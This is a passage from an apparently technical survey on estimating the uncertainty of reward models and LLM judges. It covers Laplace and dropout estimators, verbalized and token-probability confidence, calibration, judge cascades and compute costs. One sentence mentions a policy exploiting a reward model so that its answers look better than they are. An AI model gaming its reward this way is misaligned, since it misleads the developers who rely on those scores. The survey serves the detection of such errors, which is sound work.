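Last-layer Laplace also had the lowest regret among the sampling methods in a further test with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 on one of the four datasets.

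The conditions favored dropout. GPT-2 has dropout layers throughout and was pretrained with a dropout rate of 0.1. Felicioni and colleagues kept that rate, which was the best of those they tried on one of the datasets. Dropout still didn't beat the greedy policy everywhere, which suggests that deeper masks and long training with dropout aren't enough to make the method reliable. It added no computation, since Thompson sampling needs only one mask per decision.

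Tuning explains part of the ranking. The search covered 25 combinations of prior and noise variance for each Laplace method but only three settings each for dropout and the epinet. It also used only one of the datasets, which may be why the diagonal Laplace method did well on that dataset but no better than the greedy policy on movie reviews.

More fundamentally, the diagonal version treats the weights as independent, because it keeps only the diagonal of H. Suppose 100 training pairs all differ by (1, 1), each with a weight of 0.2. They determine the sum of the two head weights but give no information about the difference between them. The full H gives an uncertainty of 0.22 for a new pair that differs by (1, 1) and 1.41 for one that differs by (1, −1), while the diagonal gives 0.31 for both. For a developer who is short of memory, the full Hessian of the last layer is therefore a better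 choice than the diagonal of a larger Hessian, and the regret figures also support this choice.

It is less certain how far these results apply to reward models. The task used direct rewards instead of comparisons, with a squared-error loss for which the Laplace approximation is exact within a batch. Exploration also mattered more in the task than it does when collecting labels, because a rater's answer is informative whichever response wins. Finally, low regret shows that the draws varied enough to keep the policy from getting stuck, but an uncertainty estimate can achieve this without ranking individual errors well.

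## Asking a generative judge how confident it is

A generative judge is a language model that developers prompt to compare two responses, or to grade one, by writing a verdict. It needs no training on comparisons. The estimators described so far don't apply because a generative judge has no reward head, and outsiders usually can't read the weights or embeddings of a hosted one. Developers have to estimate its confidence from its answers instead.

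Researchers can estimate a generative judge's confidence by asking it for a probability, reading the probability it assigned to the verdict token, collecting several judgments of the same pair, or having it imitate several raters. On some benchmarks, the best judges now tend to be less confident in their wrong verdicts than in their correct ones, but they still make many errors with high confidence. No way of eliciting confidence separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

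### Four ways to elicit confidence

Verbalized confidence is a probability that the judge states in its output. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tell judges to return a verdict and a probability for every allowed label, with the probabilities summing to 1. A coarser scale can also work. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), a judge compared two stories with a reference story and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The judge agreed with human annotators on 92.8% of the 69 comparisons it rated 5, but no more often than chance on those it rated 2 or 3.

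The verdict-token probability comes from the scores, or logits, that a language model gives to each possible next token. If the verdict is a single letter and the logits are l_A and l_B, then

p(A) = e^(l_A) / (e^(l_A) + e^(l_B)) = σ(l_A − l_B)

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a difference of logits in place of the difference of scores. G-Eval, a method from 2023, applies the same idea to ratings. A judge that puts 60% probability on a rating of 4 and 40% on a rating of 5 gives a score of 4.4.

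Token probabilities have two practical drawbacks. A judge that writes out its reasoning first has usually settled on an answer before it reaches the verdict token, so the probability is close to 1 even when the reasoning was finely balanced. Many hosted services also don't return token probabilities. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models have never returned them, Google's Gemini stopped with version 3.0 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return them only in some configurations.

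The third approach is to repeat the judgment. Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, ask the same question ten times at a sampling temperature of 0.7, take the majority verdict, and use the share of answers that agree with that verdict as the confidence. Sampling at this temperature divides the logits by 0.7, so a judge with a token probability of 70% for A would choose A 77% of the time. If the judge answers immediately, ten repeats give a noisy and slightly inflated estimate of the token probability, with a standard error of about 13 percentage points. Repeats are more informative if the judge reasons first, since each can follow a different line of reasoning.

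A variant is to show the two responses in both orders and average. If p₁(A, B) is the probability given to the response shown first when the order is A, B, the averaged probability of A is

½ [p₁(A, B) + 1 − p₁(B, A)]

A judge that gives 0.95 to whichever response comes first ends up at 0.5, as it should.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, introduced simulated annotators. They take K labeled comparisons from each of N human annotators, usually five of each. For each annotator, they put that person's K comparisons in the prompt as examples and record the judge's token probabilities for the new pair. The confidence is the largest average probability of any verdict:

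c = max over verdicts v of (1/N) Σⱼ pⱼ(v)

If five simulated annotators prefer the first response with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6, the confidence is 0.7. The method needs token probabilities, five calls per pair and a small set of human labels.

### Why none of them isolates epistemic uncertainty

A judge's stated probability or token probability of 0.5 can reflect either disagreement or ignorance, as can a single reward model's. Repeating the question doesn't distinguish the two, because every answer is drawn from the same hypothesis, whereas the members of an ensemble are different hypotheses. If the verdict changes with the order of the responses, something irrelevant affected it, but this can happen on a true tie as well as on a pair the judge hasn't learned to compare.

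Simulated annotators resemble an ensemble, but they stand for people with different preferences, so the variance between them is meant to reflect disagreement among raters, which is aleatoric. Jung and colleagues found that their method abstained mostly on comparisons that people also consider subjective. The variance is useful for predicting whether a verdict will match the majority, but it is a poor reason to collect a label.

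A judge with fixed weights doesn't change when new labels arrive, so they can't reduce its uncertainty. Its confidence can help a developer decide which of its verdicts to check, but it doesn't show how much a label would reduce the reward model's uncertainty. The last-layer Laplace formula gives that directly.

Error-detection AUROC doesn't require separating the two kinds of uncertainty, so it is a fair test of a judge's confidence.

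### Fifteen judges with one output format

Li and colleagues ran the broadest recent test, comparing fourteen generative judges, two reward models and JEV, a hosted service from TypeSafe. JEV is a decision-only model, which writes no text and returns a probability for each allowed label. Its probabilities are therefore not verbalized and are closer to a reward model's preference probability.

The preference data were 1,500 pairs from RewardBench and 350 from JudgeBench. JudgeBench contains hard questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, each with one correct and one subtly wrong answer. Every generative judge returned a verdict and its label probabilities, without an explanation. The judge's confidence was the largest of these probabilities. Most reasoning models ran at low effort, and four models answered without reasoning.

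| Judge | Reasons first | Accuracy, RewardBench | Accuracy, JudgeBench | AUROC, RewardBench | AUROC, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 92.5% | 90.9% | 0.873 | 0.912 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes | 92.5% | 93.1% | 0.894 | 0.907 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | 92.9% | 93.1% | 0.865 | 0.905 |
| GPT-5.2 | Yes | 92.2% | 88.9% | 0.855 | 0.864 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | Yes | 87.5% | 72.3% | 0.867 | 0.848 |
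| Claude Sonnet 5 | Yes | 91.1% | 88.9% | 0.856 | 0.774 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Yes | 88.9% | 71.1% | 0.805 | 0.757 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | 92.1% | 76.0% | 0.793 | 0.674 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 94.3% | 87.4% | 0.883 | 0.631 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | No | 90.1% | 77.4% | 0.692 | 0.626 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Yes | 92.8% | 74.3% | 0.840 | 0.607 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 90.9% | 71.7% | 0.698 | 0.599 |
| Qwen3 32B | No | 87.5% | 66.9% | 0.635 | 0.595 |
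| GPT-4.1 mini | No | 89.1% | 64.0% | 0.628 | 0.538 |
| JEV (not verbalized) | No | 92.5% | 78.6% | 0.875 | 0.745 |

Failed calls count as errors in the accuracy columns, which mainly affects Qwen3.6. With only its valid answers counted, it scored 92.8% and 87.5%.

On RewardBench, the ten judges that reasoned first had AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.89, and the four that didn't had 0.63 to 0.70. Reasoning may give a judge evidence about its own reliability, such as a calculation that didn't work out. But most of the judges without reasoning are also older models, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. On JudgeBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.8 reasoned first but did little better than the judges that didn't, although both had done well on RewardBench. A developer therefore can't assume that a judge's AUROC on one kind of pair will carry over to another.

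### Errors made with high confidence

AUROC summarizes the whole ranking, but a developer who accepts confident verdicts and reviews the rest also needs to know how many errors are above the cutoff. For a confidence of 0.9 or more, Li and colleagues give these shares of each judge's errors:

| Judge | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 41% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 68% |
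| JEV (not verbalized) | 21% | 12% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro made about 44 errors on JudgeBench, and a person who reviewed only its verdicts with confidence below 0.9 would miss about 30 of them.

These shares don't show how often a confident verdict is wrong, because they also depend on how many verdicts are confident. On JudgeBench, GPT-6 was wrong in 2.0% of its confident verdicts and JEV in 6.5%. JEV looks better in the table partly because it was confident about only 138 of the 350 pairs, compared with roughly 300 for GPT-6. The error rate among confident verdicts matters most to someone who uses those verdicts as labels, while the shares in the table matter most to someone trying to find mistakes.

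Repeating the same request reveals few of these errors. GPT-6 gave the same verdict on all 96 repeated requests, and no judge changed more than about 9% of its verdicts. Reversing the order of the two responses helps with some judges. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its verdict on 77 pairs when the order was reversed, and it had stated a confidence of at least 0.9 on 40 of them. Averaging over the two orders raised its AUROC across both benchmarks from 0.817 to 0.905, and Qwen3.8's from 0.776 to 0.875. Averaging did not help GPT-6, whose AUROC went from 0.896 to 0.894. GPT-6 reversed its verdict on only three JudgeBench pairs, but was wrong in both orders on about 22.

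Adding a second judge gives limited protection against confident errors, because it can make the same ones. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested three inexpensive generative judges on JEV's twelve most confident errors from each of seven sets of graded criteria, such as the quality of an essay or a line of dialogue. The generative judges repeated JEV's wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. Higher reasoning effort and more expensive models made little difference. The study did not collect confidence estimates from the generative judges, so it doesn't show whether they were also sure of these answers.

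Some of the shared errors are probably due to wrong or ambiguous labels. Among items labeled by several raters, most of JEV's confident errors were on those the raters disagreed about. Li and colleagues also had people recheck 26 answers where both JEV and GPT-6 contradicted the label in HaluEval, a benchmark of made-up facts. The people agreed with the judges on 24 of them.

### Misleading style and prose without a reference

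RM-Bench measures stylistic bias using plain and elaborate versions of the same right and wrong answers. In the hard condition the wrong answer is the more elaborate one. Li and colleagues ran GPT-6, JEV and the eight-billion-parameter reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 on 500 RM-Bench prompts.

| Model | Accuracy, same style | Accuracy, wrong answer more elaborate | AUROC, same style | AUROC, wrong answer more elaborate |
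|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.8% | 90.1% | 0.847 | 0.855 |
| JEV | 85.4% | 76.6% | 0.833 | 0.750 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 87.3% | 70.6% | – | – |

When the wrong answer was more elaborate, JEV became less accurate and worse at ranking its errors, and 10.0% of its verdicts with a confidence of 0.9 or more were wrong, up from 3.9%. GPT-6 was barely affected, and the reward model lost the most accuracy. This is a reason to prefer a strong judge when a policy may have learned to write impressive-looking answers.

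Models did much worse at judging facts without a reference. Li and colleagues asked three models which of 200 general responses contained made-up facts, without giving them source text or a search tool. Human annotators had marked half of the responses as containing such facts. GPT-5.4 was right on 56.0%, GPT-4.1 mini on 54.0% and JEV on 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Their average confidence was between 0.91 and 0.96, and their AUROCs were between 0.48 and 0.51, so no confidence cutoff would have separated right verdicts from wrong ones.

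The labels may explain part of this failure, since they also come from HaluEval and nobody rechecked them for this test. Still, a judge that can't look anything up has little evidence for rejecting a plausible false claim, and its stated confidence did not show when it was likely to be wrong. When the same three models judged summaries with access to the source document, accuracy rose to about 69%. AUROC was 0.72 for GPT-5.4 and 0.69 for JEV but still only 0.45 for GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-6 was not tested.

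### Overconfidence and attempts to correct it

A judge can rank its errors well and still state probabilities that are too high. Tian and colleagues measured calibration for 14 judges on JudgeBench. GPT-4o had an expected calibration error of 0.39 with stated confidence, 0.47 with ten repeats and 0.45 with token probabilities. With stated confidence, the best judge, Qwen3-235B, had an error of 0.12, and Mistral-Nemo had 0.74.

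These figures probably overstate the problem. Mistral-Nemo's accuracy was 20% on a choice between two responses, where guessing would give 50%. The scoring must have counted something besides wrong choices as errors, perhaps ties or verdicts that changed when the responses were reordered, which widens the gap between confidence and accuracy. For GPT-4.1, Tian and colleagues report a calibration error of 0.26 on JudgeBench, while Li and colleagues report 0.14. The most recent judges are much better calibrated on these pairs, with a calibration error of 0.02 for GPT-6.

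One remedy is to change the prompt. Hsiao warned the judge that it had been consistently overconfident in the past, and asked it to argue for both answers before deciding. The test used 2,700 examples in which judges decided whether a text was faithful to its source. Together, the two changes lowered the calibration error of all ten judges, for example from 12.7% to 9.1% for GPT-5.4 and from 13.1% to 11.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Nearly all of the improvement came from the warning, and arguing both sides had almost no effect on calibration by itself.

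A warning that is the same for every example contains no information about which verdicts are wrong. It can lower the stated confidence scores without improving how they rank the verdicts, and Hsiao doesn't measure error-detection AUROC, which would test that ranking. Newer models weren't better calibrated in this test. GPT-4o's calibration error was 8.0% without the additions and 4.1% with them, both lower than GPT-5.4's.

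Temperature scaling adjusts the probabilities afterwards by dividing the log-odds by a constant T, which a developer fits on labeled examples. A T above 1 moves probabilities towards 0.5, and a T below 1 moves them away from it. Li and colleagues fitted T for JEV on small sets and measured the negative log-likelihood on new data, where lower is better.

| Benchmark | Labels used for fitting | Fitted T | A confidence of 0.9 becomes | Loss before | Loss after |
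|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 64 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.192 | 0.216 |
| JudgeBench | 32 | 2.15 | 0.74 | 0.449 | 0.475 |
| HaluEval | 32 | 4.45 | 0.62 | 0.496 | 0.304 |

Scaling helped on one benchmark and hurt on two. Some of the fitted constants implied that JEV was too confident, and others implied that it wasn't. With 32 to 64 labels, a few unusual examples can determine T. Scaling also can't change which verdicts look most uncertain, because it preserves their ranking by uncertainty when there are only two choices.

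### Stated probabilities or token probabilities

Until recently, a judge's token probabilities were more informative than its stated confidence. In tests by Jung and colleagues, GPT-4-turbo's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55 on both chatbot responses and summaries, barely above chance, while its token probability had an AUROC of 0.64 on responses and 0.73 on summaries. GPT-4-turbo is now several generations old, and the stated confidence of GPT-5.2 and its successors is far more informative.

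Hsiao argues that the preference has reversed. On summaries that experts had rated, judges' stated confidence tracked the ratings better with each newer GPT model, while G-Eval's scores fluctuated. For the two newest models, stated confidence also held up better on the more subjective criteria. However, the evidence comes from only four models. The G-Eval prompt asked for a rating on a scale, while the other prompts asked for a true-or-false verdict and a confidence, so the difference in results isn't due to the signal alone.

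Li and colleagues also compare several judges based on Qwen3.8 27B. When its answers were read from its label probabilities, without reasoning, the model was right on 83.5% of the pooled RewardBench, JudgeBench and HaluEval items. The hosted version, which reasoned briefly and stated its probabilities, was right on about 88%. Decision models that other developers had fine-tuned from the same base scored between 85.2% and 89.0% in a single pass, without writing anything. Reasoning and fine-tuning thus both seem to improve on the raw token probabilities of a general model. The best of these fine-tuned models matched JEV in accuracy and in ranking errors, and their weights are public, so developers can run them locally.

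### Simulated annotators and a guarantee of agreement

Jung and colleagues proposed simulated annotators because the usual confidence signals overestimated how often people would agree with the judge. On chatbot responses, switching from token probabilities to simulated annotators reduced GPT-4-turbo's calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095 and raised its AUROC from 0.64 to 0.72.

Most of this gain came from varying the examples in the prompt and averaging the results, not from imitating people. A control with random labels on the example comparisons still reduced the calibration error to 0.113 and raised the AUROC to 0.71. Real preferences added a little more, so developers without labels from individual annotators lose little by using majority labels.

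Their more lasting contribution is a way to set the threshold on any confidence signal so that accepted verdicts agree with people at a chosen rate. Let α be the disagreement rate the developer will tolerate and δ the acceptable chance that the procedure fails.

1. Run the judge on a calibration set with human labels, recording its confidence and whether it matches the majority of annotators.
2. For a given threshold, count the pairs with at least that confidence, and the disagreements among them.
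3. Compute an upper bound on the true disagreement rate. This is the highest rate at which so few disagreements would still occur with probability at least δ.
4. Start from a high threshold and lower it step by step for as long as the bound stays at or below α. Keep the last threshold that passes.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the judge then agrees with the majority on at least a share 1 − α of the pairs it accepts. If α and δ are both 0.1, at least 22 calibration pairs must pass the threshold, even if the judge agrees with the majority on all of them, because 0.9²² is just under 0.1. Certifying 99% agreement (α = 0.01) at the same δ takes at least 230 pairs.

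Jung and colleagues tested the procedure on summaries with 500 calibration labels and a target of 90% agreement. A cheap judge handled each pair first, and uncertain pairs went to GPT-3.5 and then, if still uncertain, to GPT-4-turbo. The system met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits, as the guarantee requires, but it gave a verdict on only 56% of pairs. GPT-4-turbo alone, with the threshold set by the observed disagreement rate instead of an upper bound on that rate, met the target less than half the time.

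The guarantee covers the average over accepted pairs, so it can hold while the judge fails badly on a rare kind of output. It also requires new pairs to come from the same distribution as the calibration set, but RLHF changes what the policy writes, so a threshold set on early outputs has no guarantee for later ones unless the developer collects new labels.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) extends the method to factual questions. If the judge's confidence is too low, the system searches the web, adds the results to the prompt and queries the judge again. If confidence is still too low, the system abstains. The search supplies evidence, and the judges of unsupported prose may have failed for lack of it, although the tests here used short factual answers. The extension also adds a second threshold, and a search over many pairs of thresholds can find one that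 passes by luck. The basic guarantee applies only to thresholds fixed in advance, so the paper also reports a stricter version that corrects for the search over thresholds.

### A cheap judge backed by an expensive one

Li and colleagues used JEV's confidence to reduce the cost of judging. JEV judges each pair in both orders. If its confidence, averaged over the two orders, reaches a threshold, they keep its verdict. Otherwise, they use GPT-6's. GPT-6 costs about $12.18 per 1,000 judgments and takes a median of 1.89 seconds, compared with $0.044 and 0.15 seconds for JEV.

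| Pairs | JEV alone | Combined | GPT-6 alone | Sent to GPT-6 | Share of GPT-6's fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 24.8% | 26.7% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 64.8% | 66.8% |
| Two new sets (570) | 76.1% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 74.2% | 75.5% |

The threshold was 0.9 for the first two rows. For the new sets, Li and colleagues chose 0.95 and 0.99 using 100 labeled pairs from each, following a protocol fixed before the test. Accuracy held up in all three rows, but the saving fell from about three quarters of the fee to one quarter as the pairs got harder for JEV.

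Setting the threshold by the observed error rate was unreliable, as it was in the tests by Jung and colleagues. In simulations, it lost more than two points of accuracy in 40% to 50% of draws. With a lower confidence bound and about 100 labels, losses that large occurred in about 5% of draws, and setting a separate threshold for each benchmark reduced that to under 1%.

The quality of the first model's confidence estimates mattered as much as its price. GPT-4.1 mini is also cheap, but its stated confidence was so uninformative that the same rule accepted its verdict on only 8% of JudgeBench pairs. Skywork, with the plain score difference as its confidence, gained 2.8 points over GPT-6 on RewardBench but lost 6.7 on JudgeBench, because it often ranked pairs there wrongly despite large score differences. Xu and colleagues also send pairs to a judge when the reward model is uncertain, as measured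 by their SNGP estimate.

Rao and Callison-Burch are less optimistic about accuracy. In their tests, combinations that put JEV first and inexpensive judges second never gained more than 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with thresholds chosen on the test data. This is consistent with the main result of Li and colleagues, a lower cost for about the same accuracy. A second judge can correct only the errors it doesn't share, and GPT-6 corrected 60 of JEV's 75 errors on JudgeBench, where answers are objectively right or wrong. There was less to correct on graded criteria, where people often disagree.

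### When a judge is worth using

The case for a judge is strongest on hard questions. On ordinary preference pairs from RewardBench, Skywork was right 94.0% of the time and GPT-6 92.5%. On JudgeBench, Skywork fell to 71.1% while GPT-6 scored 93.1%. A developer can get this advantage without training anything, and can move to a new task by rewriting the prompt. But Skywork has eight billion parameters and GPT-6 is a much larger model that reasons, so the comparison doesn't show that generative judges are better at a given size. Hard questions are also not necessarily unfamiliar ones, though they are still relevant because a policy that is exploiting a reward model produces many answers that look better than they are.

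A judge's confidence measures how sure it is of its own verdict, not how reliable the reward model is. When a confident judge disagrees with the reward model, the developer has probably found a reward model error without paying a rater. But both may make the same mistake, and the judge's high confidence then makes it less likely that anyone will check. A developer can limit this risk by sending raters a random sample of confident verdicts as well as the uncertain ones. Li and colleagues measured error rates of 2.0% to 3.5% for GPT-6's confident verdicts. At those rates, a sample of 200 would contain about four to seven errors, enough to show whether the rate had risen sharply.

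## What each estimate costs on an eight-billion-parameter model

The estimators differ in cost mainly because some run the backbone many times per output and others run it once. To compare them, take a reward model with eight billion parameters and an embedding of 4,096 numbers, and let it score a prompt and response of 500 tokens each. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter and token (a multiplication and an addition), so scoring this output takes

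2 × 8 billion × 1,000 = 1.6 × 10¹³ operations

We can call this amount one pass and use it as a convenient unit. It leaves out the attention layers' comparisons between tokens, which add at most a few percent at this length. All figures derived from it are estimates.

An Nvidia A100 GPU performs at most 312 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. At half that speed, a pass takes 0.10 seconds. Xu and colleagues measured similar times. Their eight-billion-parameter pairwise model took 107 seconds on four A100s to score all 2,985 RewardBench pairs in both orders, or 0.07 GPU-seconds per pass. On RM-Bench, it took 0.09 GPU-seconds per pass.

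### The budget

The table shows estimates of what each method adds to one trained reward model. They assume one epoch of training on 60,000 comparisons, or 120,000 outputs. Training on an output takes about as many operations as three forward passes, because computing the gradients takes twice as many as the forward pass. With LoRA it takes about as many as two, because the frozen weights need no gradients of their own. The judge is the same size as the reward model, reads the prompt and two responses, and writes 500 tokens of reasoning.

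| Estimator | Extra training, in passes | Extra storage | Extra operations per scored output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five full models | 1.4 million | 32 billion weights (64 GB) | 6.4 × 10¹³ (4 passes) |
| Eight LoRA members, rank 16 | 1.9 million | 336 million weights (0.67 GB) | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ (7 passes) |
| 20 two-layer heads of width 128 | 120,000 | 11 million weights (22 MB) | 2.2 × 10⁷ |
| Last-layer Laplace | 120,000 | 4,096 × 4,096 matrix (67 MB) | 3.4 × 10⁷ |
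| Dropout on a scalar head, 20 masks | None | None | 1.6 × 10⁵ |
| Generative judge | None | 8 billion weights (16 GB) | 3.2 × 10¹³ (2 passes) |

Each weight takes two bytes, and each entry of the Laplace matrix takes four bytes. The dropout row is for a head already trained with dropout.

Full and LoRA ensembles add millions of times more arithmetic per output than heads or Laplace. The eight LoRA members need more arithmetic than the five full models in both training and scoring, but less memory. Five full models occupy 80 GB, all the memory of the larger A100, while the LoRA ensemble fits in 17 GB. The gap is wider during training. In the usual mixed-precision setup, the optimizer and gradients bring the total to about 16 bytes per trained weight, so fully fine-tuning one model takes 128 GB before counting activations. Each LoRA adapter takes 0.7 GB on top of the 16 GB of frozen weights.

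The adapter size in the table is typical. *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (Kliukovkin, 2026) reports a median rank of 16 across 7,051 public adapters. Three quarters of them modify all seven weight matrices in each transformer block. A rank-16 adapter of this kind has 42 million weights on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model.

For heads and Laplace, nearly all of the extra training computation is the pass through the data that computes the embeddings. Once these are stored, training all 20 heads for one epoch takes about half as much arithmetic as scoring one output, and building and inverting the Laplace matrix takes less. Zhang, Ton and colleagues point out that the overhead of a last-layer estimate at scoring time grows with the square of the embedding width, not with the size of the backbone. Doubling the width to 8,192 would increase the matrix's size to 268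 MB, which is still small next to the model.

### Costs that the table leaves out

**Dropout on a DPO policy.** The scalar-head figure doesn't apply to the DPO version that Mehta and colleagues used, because the layer after the mask scores every token in the vocabulary and has to run again for every mask and every response token. With a vocabulary of 150,000, close to that of the Qwen3 models in *RewardUQ*, the layer has 614 million weights. The arithmetic for 20 masks and 500 response tokens is

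2 × 614 million × 500 × 20 = 1.2 × 10¹³ operations

This is 77% of a pass, and a 650-token response would bring it to a full pass. Storing all the vocabulary scores at once would also take 3 GB per output, though software can avoid this by processing one mask at a time. Computing the reward requires another pass through the reference policy, but computing the spread does not, because the reference probability is the same under every mask and cancels.

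Twenty dropout masks that start in the first layer take 20 forward passes through the backbone. Laplace on LoRA weights also needs a backward pass for each output, which takes about as much compute as a forward pass, not counting any work with the Hessian.

If the backbone changes, the Laplace or SNGP matrix no longer matches its embeddings, and the developer has to recompute the matrix by running the training data through the backbone again. Xu and colleagues trained for two epochs, and computing the matrix once added about 17% to their training compute.

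That is a modest amount of compute if it is needed only once, but Asghari and colleagues update their backbone after every 64 comparisons, up to 200,000 in all. Recomputing a Laplace matrix exactly after each of the 3,125 updates would take about 625 million passes, nearly 200 times as many as scoring the 16 responses they sample for each prompt. Recomputing it after every 40,000 comparisons would take 1.2 million passes. A developer could reduce the number further by estimating the matrix from a random sample of perhaps 10,000 comparisons and scaling it up. Heads suit a changing backbone better because each new batch of labels can update them.

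The SNGP layer itself adds little compute, but the pairwise model of Xu and colleagues has to read every ordered pair of responses. With four responses per prompt and 1,500 tokens per pair, this takes the equivalent of 4.5 single-response passes for each response, about as much compute as running five full models. With 16 responses per prompt, it takes 22.5 passes for each response.

To tune its LoRA ensembles, *RewardUQ* tried nine combinations of learning rate and regularization, which meant training 72 adapters for each backbone. On an eight-billion-parameter model, the same search would take 17 million passes, or about 490 hours on one A100. The study also tried 27 combinations for its heads. With stored embeddings, training all 27 for one epoch each would take less arithmetic than scoring 14 outputs. Using four GPUs with 378 GB of memory in total, the study ran heads and Laplace on backbones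 of up to 32 billion parameters, but ran LoRA ensembles and DPO dropout only on backbones of up to 4 billion.

### What batching can and cannot save

Counting operations overstates an ensemble's running time when a single model leaves the GPU partly idle. Mühlematter and colleagues tested a LoRA ensemble of 16 members that did 16 times the work of one network. It took 14.8 milliseconds per image, less than three times the single network's 5.2, while running 16 full networks in turn took 83. The ensemble used 2,335 MiB of memory, about a ninth of what the full networks would need together.

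This speedup is unlikely with an eight-billion-parameter reward model. The measurement used an 87-million-parameter vision model and one image at a time, which is too little work to fill an A100. For the reward model, reading the weights from GPU memory takes about 8 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for 1,000 tokens takes at least 51 milliseconds. A single output already keeps the GPU busy, so members run in parallel mostly share the same capacity.

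Mühlematter and colleagues' reported training times fit this explanation. With batches of 32 images, an epoch took 1,832 seconds for the LoRA ensemble and 1,824 for the 16 full networks, so LoRA was no longer faster. By the count used here, LoRA training should have taken a third less arithmetic, so the estimate of two passes may be too low.

Software can still remove some waste. One large multiplication can apply the shared weights to all members' tokens, but as *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) explains, it cannot include their adapters because each has different weights. Running every adapter separately launches many small operations that use the GPU poorly. *ALTO* (2026), a system for training many adapters at once, groups them into a single operation. It also avoids multiplying every member's tokens by every member's adapter, which for eight equal members would take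 eight times the necessary adapter arithmetic. *PLoRA* (2025) reports nearly linear speedups from packing 2 to 32 adapters together, but only for the adapter operations, which make up about 0.5% of the arithmetic in a pass at rank 16. Packing does not reduce the backbone's arithmetic.

The inference engines vLLM and SGLang can process requests for different adapters in one batch, but llama.cpp cannot. *LoRazor* (2026) tested text generation with Mistral-7B and found that a step for 256 simultaneous requests took 36 milliseconds with eight adapters and 80 milliseconds with 128. The step took longer because the existing software reserved GPU work for all 256 requests under every adapter. This overhead should matter less for scoring, because each request supplies 1,000 tokens at once instead of one per step.

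Published speedups are a poor guide to what an ensemble would gain. Kliukovkin found improvements over "vLLM" ranging from a few percent to 57.9-fold, but "vLLM" referred to at least five different setups. *LoRazor*, for example, raised throughput up to threefold over vLLM's own adapter support with 128 adapters, but by only 4% to 12% with four. An ensemble of eight is much closer to the four-adapter case. Most of these systems are also designed for traffic that uses some adapters far more than others, while an ensemble sends every output to every member.

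The LoRA ensemble still needs eight passes with caching. An ordinary reward model can process a 500-token prompt once and reuse the result for 16 responses, which cuts the tokens from 16,000 to 8,500. But results computed under one adapter are generally invalid under another, so each LoRA member has to process the prompt separately. Placing adapters only in the upper half of the layers would let all members share the lower half and reduce the eight passes to the equivalent of 4.5, but the members might then differ too little to be useful.

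For a stored set of outputs, the developer can merge one adapter into the backbone, score every output, and then do the same with the next adapter. Merging removes the adapter's extra operations, and only one copy of the weights has to be in memory.

### Why judges take longer than their arithmetic suggests

A reward model reads all 1,000 tokens in parallel, but a judge writes its reasoning one token at a time. *Block-Diagonal LoRA for Eliminating Communication Overhead in Tensor Parallel LoRA Serving* (2025) gives latencies for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with a LoRA adapter on four GPUs. In three configurations, writing 128 tokens took between 3 and 12 times as long as reading 1,024. Even at the lowest ratio, writing 500 tokens of reasoning would take as long as 13 passes, although it requires only half as much arithmetic as one pass. A judge that answers immediately avoids this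 delay, but may be worse at recognizing its own errors.

With a hosted judge, the provider's rate limit can affect running time more than the hardware does. Xu and colleagues needed 1,113 seconds to send every RewardBench pair to DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, compared with 107 for their reward model alone. The service accepted 200 requests per minute, which accounts for about 900 of the additional 1,006 seconds. Sending only the most uncertain 9% of pairs reduced the total to 245 seconds. Sending a random 9% took 208, so the judge seems to take longer on uncertain pairs.

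### Scoring every output or only a sample

An eight-billion-parameter policy that trains on every output it generates uses the compute of about six forward passes per output: one to generate it, one to compare it with the starting policy, one to score it and three to update the policy. Scoring with five full reward models raises the total to ten passes, and scoring with eight LoRA members raises it to 13, more than double. Run time increases by a smaller proportion because generation is slower than the other passes. If generation takes as long as 13 passes, five full models lengthen the run by about 22% and eight LoRA members by 39%. A judge of the same size that reasons about every output would lengthen it by about 80%.

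Asghari and colleagues used 16 responses to each of 200,000 prompts in their experiments. Scoring alone for these 3.2 million responses takes about 90 hours on one A100 with a single reward model and 730 hours with eight LoRA members. Adding 20 heads to the single model increases its total time by less than a second. At the fees Li and colleagues measured, judging each response once would cost about $39,000 with GPT-6 and about $140 with JEV.

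Collecting labels is different because it also takes a person's time. Scoring 16 responses with eight LoRA members takes 13 seconds of GPU time, while Gleave and Irving assume a rater needs five minutes to compare two responses. A LoRA ensemble is therefore practical for choosing which two of the 16 to label. Choosing one pair from a pool of 1,000 pairs would take 27 minutes per label with the ensemble, compared with a little over three minutes with heads or Laplace.

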